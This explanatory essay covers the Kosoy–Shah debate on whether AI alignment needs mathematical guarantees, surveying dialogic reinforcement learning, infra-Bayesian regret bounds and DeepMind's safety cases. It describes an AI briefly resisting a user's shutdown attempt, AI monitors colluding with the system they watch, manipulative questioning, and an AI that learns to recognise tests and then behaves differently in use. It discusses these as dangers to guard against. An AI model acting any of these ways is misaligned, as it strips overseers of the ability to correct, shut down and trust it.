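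The example also makes an unfinished B worthless, but Kosoy thought that work towards realistic mathematical models would probably produce valuable insights even if it fell short, and she was happy to prepare fallbacks. If you could build A and still try for B, you would be right about 98% of the time. The example is therefore an argument about where to put scarce effort first, and it favours Shah if intent alignment is as tractable as he thinks and its remaining failures aren't adversarial.

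### How dialogic reinforcement learning works

Kosoy contrasted intent alignment with her own scheme, dialogic reinforcement learning. An AI using this scheme asks a human questions, whereas her delegative agent watches a human act.

The AI asks its questions in a formal language, so that each answer has a definite meaning in its calculations. Few users could read such a language, so the AI annotates each question in ordinary words. A formal expression about water levels might come with the annotation "How likely is it that closing this dam would flood the village?"

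The annotation could be wrong or misleading, so Kosoy adds a debate over it, in which the user hears objections before relying on it. A question could also be manipulative in itself. To guard against this, Kosoy uses quantilization, in which the AI chooses at random from the better part of a trusted range of options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the AI picks from the best 1% of ordinary questions, no question becomes more than 100 times as likely as it ordinarily is. She planned a similar cap for the soft version of delegative reinforcement learning. The protection depends on most ordinary questions being fairly safe, an assumption Kosoy builds into the prior.

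Users also change their minds, sometimes for reasons that an AI can't model as learning from evidence. A single measure of regret by "the user's beliefs" then has no clear meaning. Kosoy solves this by treating the user at each point in the history as a separate player in a game, with the beliefs and preferences they hold at that moment. The AI looks for a policy that is an equilibrium among these players. Its regret is the sum of its shortfalls from that equilibrium, each judged by the player for that moment.

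The AI therefore has a reason to wait before doing anything irreversible if the user expects to know more later. It also has a reason to help users find out what they want and to avoid changing it. Avoiding such changes seems attractive as a defence against manipulation, but it could be awkward for ordinary moral growth. Someone who becomes a vegetarian at 40 may have discovered what they valued all along or acquired a new value, and the AI would need to tell which.

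Kosoy also formalized her extra condition, that running the AI shouldn't make things worse than not running it. She picked an event S that the AI could observe, such as the arrival of a better AI, and compared running a safe default policy until S with running the learning AI until S. In both cases, the best policy by the user's standards takes over after S.

dangerousness = expected utility with the default until S − expected utility with the AI until S

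Kosoy wants this to be close to or below zero for every S. Without the switch at S, an AI could meet the condition while destroying opportunities that only a better AI could have used. In her example, a user tries to shut the AI down. An AI with low dangerousness might briefly and harmlessly resist, but should then comply, because a long delay would reduce reward and harming the user would permanently destroy value.

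This condition is probably the closest thing in Kosoy's work to a mathematical version of what Shah wanted from intent alignment. It doesn't require the AI to be very competent, and it refers only to what the AI does. But she saw a conflict with debate, because even an AI that has become certain how a user would answer a question can't be certain that no counterargument would change the user's mind. She thought the condition might be impossible to satisfy if the scheme needs debate.

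### Sorting the 14 features

Dialogic reinforcement learning gave Kosoy a way to test Shah's position. If intent alignment is an easier goal than her own, she reasoned, some part of the scheme should be enough to achieve it. She listed 14 features and asked which were necessary for intent alignment and which only for alignment in her stronger sense. Shah's answer divides them like this:

| Shah's view | Features |
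|---|---|
| An intent-aligned AI should have them | Basic questions and answers; dealing with missing answers, inconsistent answers, changing beliefs and changing preferences |
| They are implementations, not features | Natural-language annotation; debate over annotations; quantilization of questions; quantilization of computations |
| Perhaps not covered, but important | Translating the user's "what if" judgements into the AI's terms |
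| Unsure what they are about | Self-reference in user beliefs; reverse questions; user beliefs about computations |
| Not discussed | A confidence threshold for risky actions, which Kosoy added in an edit |

Shah saw limiting manipulative questions as one way to implement the real feature, roughly that the AI doesn't manipulate the user. He wanted an implementation that aims at intent alignment, and expected the behaviours in the top row to follow from it, though not in literally every situation. Kosoy appreciated the effort but wrote that she didn't understand the answer and that discussing it further might not be productive in that format.

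Kosoy and Shah seem to have been answering different questions. Kosoy wanted to know which parts she could leave out of a design. Shah was describing how an AI with the right motivation would behave, which doesn't explain how to produce that motivation. But in her challenge, Kosoy assumed that an intent-aligned AI would be a simplified version of her scheme, and Shah had no reason to accept that. The four items he set aside as implementations include her protections against manipulation and against hostile processes inside the AI's computation, the dangers she thought good intentions wouldn't cover.

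### Kosoy's later proposals

Kosoy has since moved towards schemes that depend less on questioning the user. In a comment on *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, she outlined PreDCA, in which the AI has to find another agent, the user, and work out what that agent values. She argued that "agent" and "values" are natural concepts, so this should be easier to specify than a long list of human preferences. She preferred PreDCA to AQD, another of her proposals, because its assumptions seemed less fragile and it dealt more convincingly with hostile processes inside the AI.

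PreDCA looks close to Christiano's definition, since the AI's goal is to identify a person's values and serve them. It differs in that Kosoy wants a mathematical account of what it means to be an agent and to have values. She admits that parts of the proposal are "weird and complicated" because of the acausal attack problem, so Beta remains a difficulty.

More recently, Kosoy has written that aligning a full superintelligence, using physicalist superimitation (PSI) or something similar, may be easier than aligning an AI confined to a few narrow tasks. She would still want detailed mathematical theory as evidence that such a system was aligned before running it.

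## Can mathematical guarantees cover real AI systems, and are they needed?

Even a detailed theory would be little help if it covered only algorithms too slow to run. In the 2020 thread, Shah said he wanted results that would make him expect a system built on them to be safe and competitive. He doubted that most existing results would lead to competitive systems, because their guarantees depend on algorithms that search the whole space of hypotheses.

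### Weak and strong feasibility

Kosoy answered by distinguishing two standards of feasibility. An algorithm is weakly feasible if its running time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, or with the number of hypotheses. It is strongly feasible if its running time grows polynomially with the length of a hypothesis's description.

The gap between these standards is enormous. About 10^30 hypotheses (2^100) can be written in 100 bits. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. An algorithm whose running time grew with the cube of the description length would need about a million steps. The delegative theorem starts from an explicit list of hypotheses, so it falls under the weaker standard.

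Kosoy admitted that strong results existed only for fairly simple classes of hypotheses, such as those used by support vector machines, an older method of sorting data into categories. She thought this was because practice had advanced faster than theory, and she saw no reason in principle why strong results couldn't extend to more complex classes.

Shah thought that messy domains would almost always limit mathematical guarantees. He expected a strong result about an algorithm that handles vision or language to need some description of the environment, and he didn't think anyone could give one for the real world. He said he had mostly seen theory fail when applied to real problems, and that he wouldn't have put much faith in his abstract argument without that experience.

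Kosoy replied with an imaginary theorem about gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network by small adjustments that reduce its errors. The theorem would show that gradient descent efficiently finds nearly the best function in some class for a certain kind of network. As the network grew, that class would come to approximate every function that meets a simple smoothness condition. The theorem wouldn't involve images or grammar, and researchers would still have to argue by other means that smooth approximations are good enough for superhuman performance.

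This reduces the description of the environment to one short premise but doesn't remove it. Kosoy later told Petillo that on arbitrary data, training can be infeasible even when the network could represent the correct answer exactly. Since networks do learn, the world must have some property that helps them. She guessed that this property has to do with how the world divides into parts and scales that can be treated separately. Shah has similarly argued that a network that generalises well from real handwritten digits can also memorise the same images with random labels, so a theorem that explains the generalisation must assume something about the data.

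They therefore disagree about whether a simple, abstract assumption is enough. Kosoy's best evidence is that neural networks succeed on text, sound and images. This suggests that one general property explains their success, though nobody has managed to state what it is.

### Does safety need a special prior?

In 2019, Shah suggested that the main difficulty with delegative reinforcement learning might be finding the right set of hypotheses. Kosoy didn't think safety made this any harder. She argued that the AI would need something like the universal prior, or whatever efficient substitute general intelligence turns out to require. An AI powerful enough to cause or prevent a catastrophe must already model people, so modelling the adviser adds little. She acknowledged that the regret bound gets weaker, but not because of the prior.

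Shah felt this was wrong but had trouble saying why. He expected the actual prior to contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe. He also doubted that real systems would have anything like the universal prior.

Kosoy and Shah may have meant different things by "hypothesis". In Kosoy's theory, a hypothesis describes the world, and a safe agent and a dangerous one could have all the same hypotheses. Shah seems to have been counting possible ways to behave. Training selects behaviour directly, and safe and unsafe behaviour can get the same score. Kosoy's answer therefore works for an agent that runs her algorithm, but it is of little help with a network that developers train by scoring its behaviour.

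Kosoy's later position is also hard to reconcile with this claim. The prior she wanted as a defence against Beta includes safeguards that a very capable AI could do without, so safety seems to need something extra.

### The bridge

Even a theorem that can be proved may rest on a false assumption. Shah gave the example of engineers who prove that a bridge will stand as long as the forces on it stay below some limit. They set the limit by considering wind and cars, but never thought of resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build up into a large swing. Bridges have fallen this way, so their designers could only have failed to find a proof of safety or found one with unrealistic assumptions. Shah expected the same two outcomes in many complex real environments.

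Kosoy objected that nobody needs to list resonance as a danger, because it follows from the equations of motion. A designer who proves that a bridge is stable under all forces of certain strengths and frequencies has ruled out collapse by resonance, even if they have never heard of it.

Neither of them put numbers on this, but it's easy to do. A bridge that bends 1 centimetre under a steady load and breaks at 10 has a tenfold margin in a model with only steady loads. If the same force pulses at the bridge's natural frequency, and damping is 1% of the level that would prevent any oscillation, the standard equation gives a swing 50 times as large, or 50 centimetres. As Kosoy said, the danger follows from the equation, but only if the designer chose one that includes motion.

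For AI, choosing the equation is a large part of the problem. Kosoy's delegative model, for example, has no term for the hostile internal processes she named as an exception.

Shah told Kosoy that he was arguing only against theoretical safety guarantees, not against theory in general, and that in practice confidence in safety often comes from tests. He would be satisfied, even without a proof, if she wrote down realistic assumptions that captured safety, well enough for someone to write code that judges whether an AI system is safe. The code could reject some safe systems, provided it wasn't too conservative.

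Kosoy's standard is also somewhat flexible. She told Petillo that she would accept arguments based on well-supported conjectures, which is how cryptographers argue that their systems are secure. She agreed that tests matter, but argued in the thread that the need for theory rises with the stakes and the novelty of the task. Engineers can test the parts of a Mars spaceship on Earth, but they need theory to know what those tests imply about Mars.

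### From programming to sandwiches

Kosoy gave her own work as an example, saying that she used mathematical models to write software all the time. Shah doubted that she meant the same thing he did, and asked whether she proved theorems before writing code to check whether an item was in an array. She said that she didn't, but that she could have, because she could explain every step of her reasoning. She added that mathematicians work in the same way, since they rarely write out their proofs in full formal detail.

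That seems fair for code that a person writes, but it doesn't apply to a neural network. Developers write the training procedure, and nobody can yet explain every step by which training produces the network's behaviour. Kosoy would probably conclude from this that researchers should develop the theory, while Shah would probably conclude that they shouldn't wait for it.

Shah then asked Kosoy what she thought doesn't require a mathematical theory. He pointed out that AI safety researchers had spent a lot of effort predicting, without any such theory, whether humanity is doomed if it has no proof of safety. Kosoy joked that she had made a sandwich that morning without one. Shah replied seriously that the ingredients were presumably in a slightly different arrangement from any she had seen before, so she had extrapolated. He saw no qualitative difference between that and informal arguments about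 AI risk, and asked why she trusted one and not the other.

Her answer became the 2020 essay. In it, Kosoy treats mathematics as an addition to intuition and ordinary verbal reasoning, and gives five reasons why it helps:

1. Other people can check a mathematical argument and build on it without misunderstanding its definitions.
2. The person making the argument can examine it too, including for biases that intuition would hide.
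3. Mathematical language gives a better measure of simplicity than human intuition, which evolution fitted to ancestral life. People explained nature in human terms for millennia.
4. Mathematics can give precise numbers. Kosoy wasn't sure how much this matters for alignment, where she expected rough estimates at best.
5. Computers can simulate a mathematical model.

She then named three differences between sandwiches and AI risk. Making a sandwich resembles tasks that people have always done, whereas it takes years of study just to understand the question of AI risk. Sandwiches also have to suit human tastes, which people judge well by intuition, whereas AI risk depends on what kinds of agents can exist. Finally, a cook can make many bad sandwiches without serious harm, but errors with a powerful AI might do too much damage, and mathematics lets people reach conclusions from less data.

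The last difference matters most, because Kosoy's own example of deep learning weakens the case for the other two. Deep learning is far from ancestral life and has little to do with human tastes, yet by her account it succeeded with only modest help from theory, because trial and error was easy. So whether AI safety needs theory depends largely on whether developers can learn enough from tolerable errors.

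A mathematician objected in the comments that research mathematics is often fuzzy and intuitive, and that its ability to produce numbers doesn't make it necessary for alignment. Kosoy replied that people agree much more easily on whether a proof is valid than on whether an informal argument is, and that computers can check proofs. This defends her first reason well but does little to answer Shah's complaint about the assumptions.

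Kosoy later judged that hardly anyone in the debate had changed their mind, but she still stood by the essay. She thought both sides would have to work harder to state their cruxes, the specific points on which their conclusions depend.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Shah made some concessions on infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy and Appel's theory of partial hypotheses. Even an ideal learner can have trouble without partial hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) describes a sequence in which the even-numbered bits always follow a rule, but the odd-numbered bits prevent a universal predictor from ever becoming reliably confident of the even ones. The paper also cites a theorem by Kosoy in which a forecaster learns such partial rules under certain conditions.

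An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst probability distribution in its set. Shah explained the main technical difficulty in the Alignment Newsletter, after Kosoy's 2021 interview on AXRP helped him understand the theory. Suppose the set contains distributions A and B, and the agent observes something that had a 50% chance under A and a 1% chance under B. The agent should then give A more weight. But if it multiplies A's values by 0.5 and B's by 0.01, B's values become tiny, and B looks like the worst case whatever the agent does.

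The solution is to keep counting the value that the agent would have received had it observed something else. In this illustration, that value is 0.8 under both distributions, and the agent has two possible actions:

| | Action X | Action Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value under A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Value under B | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worst case after multiplying only | 0.002 (B) | 0.006 (B) |
| Worst case with the other value included | 0.70 (A) | 0.50 (A) |

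With multiplication alone, the agent picks Y, which suits the distribution that the evidence counts against. With the correction it picks X.

Shah called the theory "significant progress" towards understanding agents that are part of the world they reason about, but he found its reliance on the worst case odd. As far as he could tell, planning for the best case would give the same results if one adjusted the rest of the theory, and he suspected that many other rules would work too.

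In a later discussion, another alignment researcher argued that infra-Bayesianism makes the kind of realistic assumption that Shah had found missing from learning theory. It assumes that some partial description of the world is accurate and useful. If an agent that believed this description would earn a decent reward, the infra-Bayesian agent will eventually do at least as well. Shah wrote that he was "pretty convinced" the assumption was reasonable. He didn't think the existing work had made much progress on his concerns, but agreed that it could plausibly help in the end.

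### What the newer theorems cover

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, turned this idea into general regret bounds. One of their examples is a self-driving car whose model predicts traffic partly from physics and common driving habits, and leaves the quirks of individual drivers open. They compare the learner with what the true partial model can guarantee:

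Regret after T rounds = T × best reward per round that the model guarantees − expected total reward of the learner

This is a weaker standard than ordinary regret. If the model guarantees only 0.3 per round, a learner that earns 0.3 has no regret, even if it could have earned 0.9.

For reinforcement learning in episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, their bound after T episodes grows roughly like H√(S³AT). With 100 states and 10 actions, it is no better than a trivial bound until at least about 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A picture of 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10^30 possible states. Dividing the learning into episodes also limits the harm a trap can do. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

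*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for a simpler problem. In a bandit problem, the learner chooses repeatedly among options, and its choices have no lasting effect on the environment, so there are no traps. Here the options are points in one ball and the outcomes are points in another, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that partly determines the average outcome of each option. The running time grows polynomially with the number of dimensions even though there are infinitely many hypotheses, which looks like strong feasibility for a small class.

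The class is hard to enlarge. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex (a many-dimensional version of a triangle) or if the equations are slightly more complicated, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist in either case. These results give Shah's doubts some support, but they concern the worst case. Real problems may have structure that makes them easier, as the success of neural networks suggests.

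Working mostly by themselves, Kosoy and Pathak first proved that regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given their notes, improved this to about √T. Over a million rounds, this lowers the bound from roughly 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Shah originally objected that Kosoy's kind of rigour would take too long. AI systems that can do some of the mathematics weaken that objection, although they may also leave less time before the theory is needed.

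In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working prototype of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It had lower worst-case regret than classical agents, but only on small problems with no states and finitely many outcomes.

All this is still a long way from a neural network trained on text. Kosoy told Petillo that her theory could still matter in three ways. Researchers could combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it to design new algorithms they understand from the start. Failing that, they could design practical systems by analogy with algorithms that have proven guarantees, as they have done with some deep learning methods. The third way is probably the easiest, but the practical system wouldn't have any guarantees.

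### How Shah's team argues for safety

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe AI risks. They write that theoretical guarantees could be more robust than other methods but might not be ready in time. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected AI capable of threatening humanity to be several decades away. This difference in timelines alone could justify quite different research priorities.

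Instead of a theorem, Shah and colleagues want a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. They describe four kinds for misalignment:

- **Inability:** the AI is too weak to cause severe harm. They warn that this argument may soon stop applying.
- **Supervision:** people or monitoring systems would catch harmful outputs in time. This could fail if AI monitors colluded with the system they were watching.
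- **Incentives:** training encouraged the intended goal. It is unclear how to show that training covered enough of the situations that the AI will meet.
- **Understanding:** researchers know the model well enough to certify that its outputs are safe without checking every input. They are currently far from this.

The weakness in the incentives argument is the extrapolation problem Kosoy raised in 2020. Shah and colleagues deal with it partly by assuming that general capabilities won't jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grow gradually. Under that assumption, developers can test their methods at each stage, and the methods don't have to work for arbitrarily capable systems.

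Kosoy replies that a trend can hide an abrupt change further on. She told Petillo that people who extrapolate from current systems look one step ahead and miss the cliff three steps away. Such a change could happen even if capability grew smoothly. An AI that gradually got better at recognising tests could pass all of them and then behave differently in use.

Shah and colleagues accept that some dangers don't allow trial and error. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis. Those scientists could rely on well-tested physics, but nothing comparable exists for neural networks. Shah and colleagues recommend investing in some longer-term research that might help, including formal methods, the science of deep learning, and Kosoy's field, agent foundations.
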